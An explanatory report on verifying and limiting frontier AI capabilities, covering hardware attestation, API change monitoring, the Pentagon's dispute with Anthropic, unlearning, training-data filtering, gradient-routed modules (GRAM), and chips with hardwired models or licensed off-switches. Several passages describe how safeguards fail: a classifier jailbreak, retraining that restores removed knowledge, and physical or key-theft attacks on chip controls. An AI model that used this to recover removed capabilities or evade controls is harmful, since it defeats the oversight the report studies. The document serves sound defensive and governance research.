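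1. The chip's maker gives each chip a secret key and publishes a certificate for it. Anyone can then recognise the chip's signature, but nobody without the key can produce it.
2. As the machine loads its software, including the model's weights, it computes a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents, and changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code.
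3. The software runs in a sealed part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside.
4. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. The new number shows that the company isn't replaying an old statement.
5. The customer checks the signature against the certificate and compares the hashes with a published list.
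6. The customer encrypts the request so that only the sealed part can read it. This prevents the company from attesting to one machine and answering from another.

Cai and colleagues think this could lead to much stronger guarantees than tests on text can give. It requires companies to adopt the technology and publish hashes for their models. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a company could publish one without giving away its product.

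Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so a hash of the weights would not distinguish them. To show which setting is in force, the attestation would also have to cover the classifiers, the fallback model, the software that directs each request and the list of customers with special access. If the software fetches any of these after it starts, the signed hashes won't show what it fetched.

Even complete attestation would not prove what the model can do, so somebody would still have to test it. Attestation could show that a particular classifier screens every request, but not that the classifier recognises the dangerous ones. The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June would have worked equally well on a machine fully attested to be running the software Anthropic said it was.

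Attestation can, however, connect such a test to later use. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a test in which a developer supplies a model, an evaluator supplies questions, and both agree on the code that will run them. Both learn the result, but neither sees what the other supplied. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes how auditors could evaluate a model without access to its weights. If the result included the model's hash and the public service later attested to the same hash, customers would know they were using the tested model. The score would still be only a minimum for what the model can do.

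Rival governments would need more than this, because the state that owns a data centre can take its chips apart. The UN board warns that the confidentiality built into recent chips is probably not secure against every state. The board found no consensus on hardware-based verification strong enough for use between states. Optimists expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it impossible.

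Cryptographic proofs could reduce the need to trust the chip, because they show that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's weights. But generating them takes a lot of computation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that one earlier system took several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards. *IMMACULATE* (2026) is an attempt to make such audits practical, with little extra computation for honest companies.

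### Changes after the check

A company can change a software setting seconds after an auditor finishes, so some researchers monitor services continuously. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply and recorded the probabilities that each endpoint reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from hour to hour, but a sudden and lasting shift suggests that someone has changed the model or the system that runs it.

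They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Nearly all affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. They had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two never replied and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. The method works only on endpoints that report probabilities, and 23% of those they tried did. Anthropic's service did not report them in March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues.

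In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement. They look for prompts at which two different first tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a tiny change in the model makes one more likely than the other. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, and 8 changed and stayed changed. In one case, the company confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents a year for an average endpoint.

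The customer can't learn from either method what changed or why. Both methods are also poorly suited to detecting safeguards that apply only to certain subjects. For example, a new biology classifier might block half of a scientist's questions without changing the reply to "x".

The company itself may not know what its customers are getting. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. Anthropic could inspect everything and still missed the problem, just as the crew at Minot loaded real warheads by mistake when they could have checked.

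### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Monitoring reveals a change only after it has happened, which may be too late for a customer such as an army. What a supplier might later do to its model became a central question in a legal dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred using Claude for autonomous killing in war or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, gives the sequence of events. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and demanded that the company accept such a term by the 27th. Anthropic refused on the 26th.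 On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon. Huamani (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

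The Pentagon feared that its supplier would lower a capability setting, perhaps during an operation, while people who worry about these settings usually fear that someone will raise one. In both cases, the customer or the public depends on a setting that another party controls.

Anthropic says the government is punishing it for a disagreement. It had asked for assurances on two uses, and the government rejected any restrictions. Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reports the company's argument that the legal principles at stake affect every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. After the September ruling, Anthropic said it "respectfully disagrees", and on 13 October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, list the case as still open in November.

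The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already sided with Anthropic on a parallel designation under a different law. In August the judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record that the government submitted to justify its actions "slim."

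The California court examined why the government had acted against Anthropic, while the appeals court examined whether Hegseth had sufficient grounds and authority under a law on supply chains. The appeals court's majority also relied on the claim that it was reasonable to fear what Anthropic might do, which is much weaker than the claim that Anthropic had tampered with a model.

How reasonable the fear is depends partly on where the model runs. If requests go to the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the answers at once. If the customer keeps a fixed copy of the weights on its own machines, the supplier can influence only later versions, which the customer can refuse if it accepts falling behind. Holding the weights gives the customer control closer to what a government has over its own bombs, but the supplier could have trained a behaviour into the weights beforehand. Attestation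 wouldn't reveal such a behaviour, and the UN board judges current methods of examining a model's inner workings inadequate for verifying those workings to another party.

### Auditors with inside access

An auditor inside the company can see what tests of the model's answers cannot reveal, such as which classifiers are active, which customers are exempt from them and the record of past changes. Six companies have now promised to hire one. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in early December 2026. The companies have until 31 December to hire external auditors and form internal teams, both to monitor the safety of their models.

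The commitment is part of an accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that a company faces no penalty for missing the date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before settling the standards. As in financial auditing, the companies will also be the auditors' clients, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

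How useful auditors are for checking capability settings will depend on how often they look. Under New START, confidence that missile tubes remained sealed depended on repeat visits, and software changes far faster than a submarine. Anthropic has changed Fable's safeguards at least three times since July, so an auditor's report from that month would already be out of date. An auditor would need notice of every change or continuous access to the company's records to vouch for the setting in force on a given day.

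## Can a capability be taken out of the model instead of being blocked?

An auditor who follows every change to Fable's classifiers is still checking only the software around the model. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that neither classifiers nor training a model to refuse harmful requests changes what the model knows, so a determined attacker may still get at that knowledge.

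These safeguards also depend on guesses about what a user intends. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about a virus's surface proteins, which could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. A system based only on the text will turn away some researchers and help some attackers. Wrong guesses would matter much less if the public version of the model lacked the knowledge.

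### Unlearning

Researchers have tried to remove knowledge from finished models through a process called unlearning. The developer trains the model a little further so that it does badly on the unwanted subject and as well as before on everything else, but the effect tends not to last. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites a series of studies in which retraining on a tiny number of examples brought the supposedly removed abilities back, so unlearning seems to block access to the knowledge more than it erases it.

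Sometimes the abilities return by accident. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, a leading technique that scrambles a model's internal handling of harmful text. The technique rapidly stopped working when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. A customer who adapted such a model for an innocent purpose could undo the safeguard without knowing it.

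### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead filter the unwanted subject out of the text before training, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models this way on 550 billion tokens of text. They removed about 8% of the documents, those containing at least two terms from a list of specialist biological words. For one version, they used a classifier to restore some harmless documents for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

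The filtered models did poorly on questions about biology with possible military or terrorist uses, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models still resisted relearning it, even though this was more than ten times as much retraining as the best unlearning methods could withstand.

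O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone equipped to retrain a model briefly could do so for longer. They expect good text to be harder to get than computing power. The biology dataset used in these tests is a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, and its makers reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying questions. Nobody has yet established how much harder it would be to assemble the dangerous material.

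Filtering may work better when it removes individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, a method described in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). In models with 1.8 billion weights, this made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject, and the effect grew with the amount of computation used in training.

But filters make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier O'Brien's team built could catch 98% of the hazardous biology, but at that setting only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Loosening a filter keeps more useful science in the training data but also lets more dangerous passages through. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, so the passages a filter misses may matter more as models grow.

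Filtering also produces a model with one fixed set of abilities. A company that wants one version with advanced virology for vetted laboratories and another without it has to train two models. To switch four subjects on and off independently, it would have to train 2^4 = 16 models. That would be like building a new Mod of the B61 for every yield, and training a leading model costs far too much to repeat that many times.

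### Storing a subject in one place

To get several versions from one training run, a developer has to control where the model stores each subject. Ordinary training spreads a subject through the whole network. For each piece of text, the computer works out how a small change to each weight would have improved the model's prediction, then adjusts all the weights accordingly. The list of these changes is called the gradient. Cloud and colleagues proposed a method called gradient routing, which blocks part of the gradient so that text on a chosen subject changes only the weights set aside for it.

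Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed a single token, the word "California", to one position in the model's internal signals. Related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" also became strongly linked to that position, although nobody had routed them there. They call this useful side effect absorption. Once part of a network specialises in a subject, it tends to pick up related material that the developer never labelled.

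Absorption could help with a filter's mistakes. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removing the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the Spanish weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. In models of 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones leaked less.

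The same team removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They had to retrain it on 92 million tokens of biology to bring its biology back to the level of an unfiltered model, the same amount as for a strictly filtered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million. The team's method slowed learning of general knowledge by about 5% or 6%. Shilov and colleagues also noted that one training run gave a developer two models, one with the biology weights and one without.

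### How GRAM works

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this to several subjects at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Most of the team works at AE Studio, a technology company, and two members work at Anthropic. The team described the method on Anthropic's research blog in July 2026.

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and part of each layer is a block of artificial neurons that transforms the signal passing through. GRAM keeps this block as a shared core and adds a much smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged block is the sum of the active parts:

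h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the signal entering the block, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its corresponding part is on and 0 if it is off, and the core is always on. If only the virology module is active, the output is the core's result plus the virology module's.

The type of text determines which weights the model uses and which ones learn.

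| Training text | Weights used to predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, and sometimes one module picked at random | All the weights in use |
| Virology | Core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core only some of the time |
| Unlabelled, in one experiment | Core and all modules | All |

Turning on a randomly chosen module during training on general text teaches the model to work well with or without that module. In the main experiments, the general weights still learned from some of the sensitive text (30% of the batches in one experiment and half in another), although Anthropic's summary describes them as frozen during this training. More freezing isolates a subject better but makes the model worse at that subject when the module is on.

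After training, the developer can switch each module on or off independently. Four modules therefore give sixteen versions, which would take sixteen training runs with filtering. In the experiment on sensitive subjects, the extra weights in use with one module on added at most 10% to these blocks.

### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues compare their models with a baseline, an ordinary model of the same size trained on all the text. They ask how far through its training the baseline had come when it could predict a given kind of text equally well:

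compute ratio = baseline steps needed to match the model's loss / baseline steps in the full run

Loss is the prediction error described earlier as log-perplexity. Suppose the baseline trains for 100,000 steps, and a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did after 50,000. That model's compute ratio for virology is 0.5. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer wants to keep and as low as possible for removed subjects. The researchers fit a smooth curve to the baseline's progress, so a model that predicts better than the finished baseline can score above 1.

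A ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean half of the capability is gone. Models learn fastest at the start, so a model halfway through training is already close to its final loss. The fitted curve has roughly the form loss = A × s^(-α), where s is the number of steps. If α were 0.1, for example, a model with a ratio of 0.5 would have a loss only about 7% higher than the baseline's.

### Children's stories

In the smallest experiment, the researchers trained a model with 26 million weights on two million computer-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions each had a module. For comparison, the researchers also trained five models on filtered data. The data for one model left out all four of these topics, and the data for each of the others included only one of the four.

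GRAM averaged a compute ratio of 0.95 on topics the researchers kept and 0.77 on topics they removed, compared with 0.96 and 0.78 for filtering. One GRAM model therefore performed almost the same as the five filtered models. In a sample story, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside his home before dawn. The model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

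Removal worked much better for some topics than for others. With all four modules off, the ratio was 0.61 for deadlines but 0.90 for bygone eras, and the filtered models showed the same pattern. A model evidently learns a lot about stories set in the past from the 44 general topics. When the researchers increased the number of modules to 20, the gap between kept and removed topics narrowed slightly but persisted.

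### Four dual-use subjects

The next experiment was more realistic. The models had 800 million weights and learned from 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They also learned from about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code.

The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and LoRA, a common way of adding a small set of weights to a finished model. For the LoRA version, they trained a model on filtered text and then trained a separate set of added weights on each subject. To test whether a removed subject would come back, they retrained each model on about 0.5 million tokens of text about it.

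| Method | General text | Kept subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, five models | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM, one model | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA, one model | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt, five models | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looked best until the retraining, which restored its performance on the removed subjects almost to the baseline's level. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA all resisted retraining much better. GRAM was no better than LoRA, and slightly worse at keeping removed subjects from returning, so this experiment gives a developer little reason to choose GRAM, the more complicated method.

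The retraining test was also mild. It used about 1.3% of the text on each subject that the full model had learned from. O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many tokens in their attack. Roland and colleagues say their test represents an attacker with limited means, and that someone with much more text or computing power should expect to recover part of the knowledge, even from a filtered model.

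Results also varied widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In the version that keeps only virology, Roland and colleagues found that the ratio for Lisp fell to 0.07, so that subject almost disappeared. Nuclear physics fell only to 0.65 and cybersecurity to 0.76. The LoRA version scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although its base model had never seen the cybersecurity papers. Most of the remaining cybersecurity knowledge must have come from general text, which contains plenty about computers and networks. Cybersecurity, the hardest of these three to remove, is one of the main subjects that Anthropic now restricts in Fable.

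GRAM did better than LoRA when the researchers turned on all four modules together, which they had never done in training. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.98 to 0.95, while LoRA's fell from 0.95 to 0.78. GRAM's score on general text also fell, from 0.96 to 0.90, so its modules still interfere with one another slightly. The main results cover only versions with one module or none, and most other combinations are untested.

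### When half the labels are missing

All these experiments assumed that the developer knows the subject of every piece of text. The researchers therefore hid half of the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. For filtering and LoRA, they treated the unlabelled text as general, so the core learned from any sensitive material in it. For GRAM, they left every module on for the unlabelled text and let all the weights learn from it.

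GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. This is the strongest result in GRAM's favour, because no company can label its training text perfectly. The researchers attribute the lower ratio to absorption. Once the virology module specialises, an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes that module, and the knowledge disappears when the developer deletes the module.

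The advantage shrank after retraining, when GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76 and filtering's stayed at 0.85. Roland and colleagues also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results. They hid the labels on a fixed half of the data, whereas a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of passages, such as those in unusual wording. They list such errors among the questions they still want to study.

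### Larger models

The researchers also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training text for larger models. In each model they kept virology and removed the other three subjects. The table gives the compute ratios for the removed subjects at five of the sizes.

| Weights | Filtering | GRAM | Filtering after retraining | GRAM after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
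| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering throughout, and both methods removed more of the capability, relative to the baseline, as the models grew. Small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the details of a subject, which they can't learn without papers on it.

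Part of the improvement after retraining comes from the design of the test. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens per subject. That was about 20% of the text on the subject in the smallest model's training data, but only about 0.2% for the largest model. An attacker whose resources grew with the models might do better than the table suggests.

The results for the two largest sizes also come from one training run each, so nobody knows how much they would vary between runs. In the 5-billion run, GRAM's ratio for virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, rose to 1.51. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined updates during training. They had been training the model on extra sensitive text to compensate for a weakness in the old procedure, and they didn't reduce the amount when they switched to a better one. The explanation is plausible, and a smaller experiment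 supports it, but they have not repeated the large run.

According to the blog post, larger models are still better at a removed subject than smaller ones in absolute terms. The ratio falls because they are further behind a full model of their own size. For the risk of biological weapons, the absolute level matters, so a large model with virology removed could be more useful to an attacker than a small model with nothing removed.

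### A module as a dial

A module doesn't have to be fully on or off. In another test on the 800-million model, the researchers multiplied one module's output by a number *t* between 0 and 1:

h_out = core(h_in) + t × module(h_in)

As *t* increased, the model's score on that subject rose steadily from its level with the subject removed to about the baseline's, while its score on general text stayed flat. LoRA's add-ons behaved the same way. A forum post, *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, had earlier suggested removing a subject by degrees, for example by 25% or 50%.

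This is the closest published equivalent to the B61's dial. Unlike an effort setting or Fable's fallback, it changes the model itself, so the model answers with more or less of its knowledge of one subject. But the settings don't correspond to known amounts of capability. The researchers measured how well the model predicted text on the subject at each setting, and nobody has tested how much practical help the model would give a virologist at a setting of 0.5.

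### What GRAM has not shown

Every experiment measured only how well a model predicts text. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on real tasks, but not reliably enough to certify that a dangerous skill is gone. Models with nearly the same loss, or prediction error, can differ greatly in capability, as Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models showed.

Those differences arise mainly in later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which GRAM's models never went through. Roland and colleagues don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. For instance, if a company rewarded a model for solving security problems while the cybersecurity module was off, the core might learn the skill itself.

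Some subjects may also overlap too much with ordinary knowledge to be removed separately. Virology depends on cell biology, and much of hacking depends on knowing how normal software works. A developer who removes enough to make the model safe may also make it useless to students and doctors. The results for cybersecurity suggest that filtering has the same problem, so a better way of routing gradients wouldn't solve it.

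GRAM would also complicate training, a company's most expensive process. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion weights, far fewer than a leading model has, and a mistake in a full-sized training run could waste a lot of money. GRAM has not been used in any of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic writes that it is "not sure it ever will be."

### Could a model work out what is missing?

When the team posted its work on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning and re-derive missing knowledge. A strong model without its virology module might still get the missing facts from virology papers a user supplied, or work them out by reasoning.

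Roland and colleagues replied that the objection applies equally to filtering, and that both methods would still help. A company running the model on its own servers could watch for large amounts of virology in a user's requests and step in before the model gave dangerous instructions. The attacker would also have to pay for the model to read millions of tokens of material that a full model already learned in training.

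Experiments support the objection. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biological threats, and the models did well when the relevant passage came with the question. Circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use such passages, so combining it with filtering helped, but no combination stopped an attacker who both supplied the passage and retrained the model.

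The reply is reasonable for models on a company's own servers, though it relies again on the monitoring that removal was supposed to make less important. It is weaker for open weights, because nobody can watch what a person gives a model on their own computer. The attacker would still have to find the right papers, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find them could also read them without a model. That is less reassuring if the model understands the papers much better than the attacker does.

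### Switched off or deleted

On a company's server, a software setting turns a module off, but the module's weights stay in storage. Changing one m from 0 to 1 restores the capability for one customer or for all of them. Anyone who stole the complete set of weights would get every module.

A switched-off module still protects better than a classifier against jailbreaks, which work by getting the model to use knowledge it has. A cleverly worded request can't reach weights that take no part in the calculation, so the attacker gets only what the core knows about the subject, though for cybersecurity that could still be a lot.

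If the company deletes the module before handing over the weights, the recipient can't switch it back on because it isn't in the file. The limit is permanent unless someone retrains the model. The company can keep a complete copy for itself, as the United States kept its larger warheads when it fixed the yield of the W76-2.

Deletion also makes the limit easier to inspect. A hash of the weights can't show whether a module is on, because the file is the same either way, but it does change if the module is deleted. Anyone who receives the weights can also test them at length and try retraining them to see how quickly the model relearns the deleted subject. Such tests could expose a poor removal, though they couldn't prove that a better attack would fail.

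However, once a company has released a model's weights openly, it can't repair a poor removal the way Anthropic repaired Fable's cybersecurity classifier in June, because copies of the weights stay wherever people have saved them.

### Anthropic's position on open weights

Removing capabilities before a model's release became relevant to a policy dispute in July 2026. Reports suggested that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights, and some people accused Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, of wanting a ban to protect its business.

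Anthropic replied that it had never advocated such a ban. It called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that keeping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals. It does think open weights may carry more risk than closed ones, because their makers can hardly restrict or monitor them and can't withdraw them. It also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. It fears that in biology, someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years.

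Anthropic wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models before release, whether their weights are open or closed. It called the work on modular training a promising way to make open models safer. Roland and colleagues likewise suggest that developers could delete sensitive modules before publishing a model. A model released that way could too easily pass a test of its answers alone, as MaxEnt's results show. Testers would also have to retrain it, using at least as much text and computing power as they expect an attacker to have.

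## Could an AI model's setting be fixed in hardware, and what would that cost?

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain them, because the weights are a file that a computer can easily change. Retraining would be much harder if the weights were part of a chip's wiring. Taalas, a company in Toronto, has built such a chip to make a model faster and cheaper to run. Researchers have also proposed chips that work only with a regulator's permission, or that can't work together in large numbers. All of these designs put a limit into hardware, but none limits a model's capability the way a B61's dial limits the bomb's yield.

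### A chip that runs one model

An ordinary AI chip can run any model that fits in its memory, and its owner can switch models by loading another file. Much of the chip's work is fetching weights from that memory. The company Taalas got rid of the separate memory. Bajic, who co-founded and runs Taalas, describes its first product, the HC1, in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The HC1 has the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in its circuits.

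The user can still change the context length, which is how much text the model can take into account at once, and a small set of LoRA add-on weights, which leave the weights built into the circuits unchanged. The chip can't run any other model.

Taalas says the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times as many as the best competing hardware, with a tenth of the power and a twentieth of the cost to build. *AI inference cast in silicon*, an article on the German technology site Heise, reports almost 16,000 tokens a second from the company's public chatbot, which supports the claim about speed. An Nvidia H200, a widely used AI chip, produces about 230 on the same model. At launch, no outsider had published measurements of the HC1's power use or cost.

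The speed comes with some loss of quality. Taalas stored the weights in a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. A 3-bit number can take 8 values and a 6-bit number 64, compared with up to 65,536 for the 16-bit numbers common in published weights. Bajic acknowledges that this makes the model somewhat worse than it is on ordinary chips, and plans to use a standard 4-bit format in the next generation. Test results for Meta's original weights therefore apply only approximately to the HC1, and anyone relying on the chip's limits would have to test the chip itself.

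Taalas says it can turn a model it has never seen into hardware in two months. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026), a Chinese trade report, gives the company's explanation that only two of the chip's more than 100 layers change from one model to the next. The first product, the HC1, doesn't demonstrate that pace. Taalas announced it in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released Llama 3.1, the model it runs. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, guessed from the old number format that new models must take quite a long time. Some of the delay went into designing the chip, so a second model should be quicker.

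The model is also small enough that a compressed version runs, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hand-sized hobbyist computer, according to Heise. Taalas planned to put a leading model on its second-generation chip this winter. CBINEWS reports that this chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, so a leading model would presumably have to be spread over many chips.

The large chipmaker AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine Taalas's technology with its own general-purpose AI chips. According to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), AMD completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, of which up to $1.4 billion is conditional.

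The HC1 permanently fixes which model it runs, but what a user can get from that model still varies. Roland and colleagues used LoRA add-ons to teach models subjects missing from their training text, and an HC1 owner might do the same to the extent that the chip has room for add-ons. A user can also paste technical papers into the model's context.

Fast hardware can also make a weak model more useful to someone who can check its answers automatically. A model with a 2% success rate is almost sure to succeed at least once in 228 independent tries. If each try takes 1,000 tokens, the HC1 could make all 228 in about 13 seconds, while the H200 would need more than 16 minutes at Heise's figure for a single user.

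### Licences that a chip has to renew

Most proposals for limits in AI hardware control whether a chip works and leave the choice of model to its owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed adding a hardened security module to every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it, was genuine and up to date. It could also require a valid operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically.

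Many of the parts already existed. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorised apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But CNAS acknowledged that companies don't usually design such features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to close the gaps. It suggested making chips tamper-evident in the meantime, so that inspectors could see whether someone had tried to alter them.

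*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that might need no new hardware. A licence would be a small file naming one chip and the number of clock cycles, the basic steps of a chip's work, that it may run. The regulator would sign the file cryptographically so that the chip could check that it was genuine. The chip would count down as it worked and halt at zero until its owner supplied a new licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in about six days.

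Only the regulator could issue more cycles, and it could shut down a smuggler's chips just by not renewing their licences. Petrie thought that Nvidia's H100 already had the necessary security features and that the system could be ready within a year. The design is open to physical attacks, such as tampering with the meter that counts the cycles. Petrie expected these attacks to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. An owner could also save up licences in advance, or someone could steal the regulator's signing key.

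Intel already sells a similar service, On Demand, which O'Gara and colleagues cite. Customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have. They have little reason to attack the hardware with laboratory tools, but a government that wanted to evade an AI treaty might do so.

### Thousands of off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks through each chip, because a single security module would give an attacker a single target. Each block would control a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and keep its own allowance.

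1. When the chip powers on, each block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner sends it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for that number and sends it back. The number is new each time, so an old licence won't work.
4. The block checks the signature and raises its allowance.
5. The allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip.

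The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to hardware hidden in a shielded room. Each block would use fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Petrie proposes so many blocks because an attacker would have to defeat them all without damaging the circuits beside them. If an attacker could safely disable any one block 99.9% of the time, the chance of disabling 10,000 in a row would be 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. But this holds only if the blocks fail independently, and someone who stole the signing key could simultaneously unlock every block that relied on it. Petrie recognises this, and suggests mixing several designs on one chip and requiring several parties to sign each licence.

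Petrie also lists physical attacks, including editing the circuits with precision tools, disrupting the chip's voltage to make it skip a check, and planting a back door during manufacture. The main goal is to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a government that attacks the chips openly. Petrie doesn't specify who the authoriser would be, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement.

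The off-switch is only a proposal. New hardware takes years to design, and replacing what people already own takes longer. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If growth continued at that rate and every new chip had off-switches, chips without them would still supply half the total after ten months and an eighth after 30.

### Limits on linking chips

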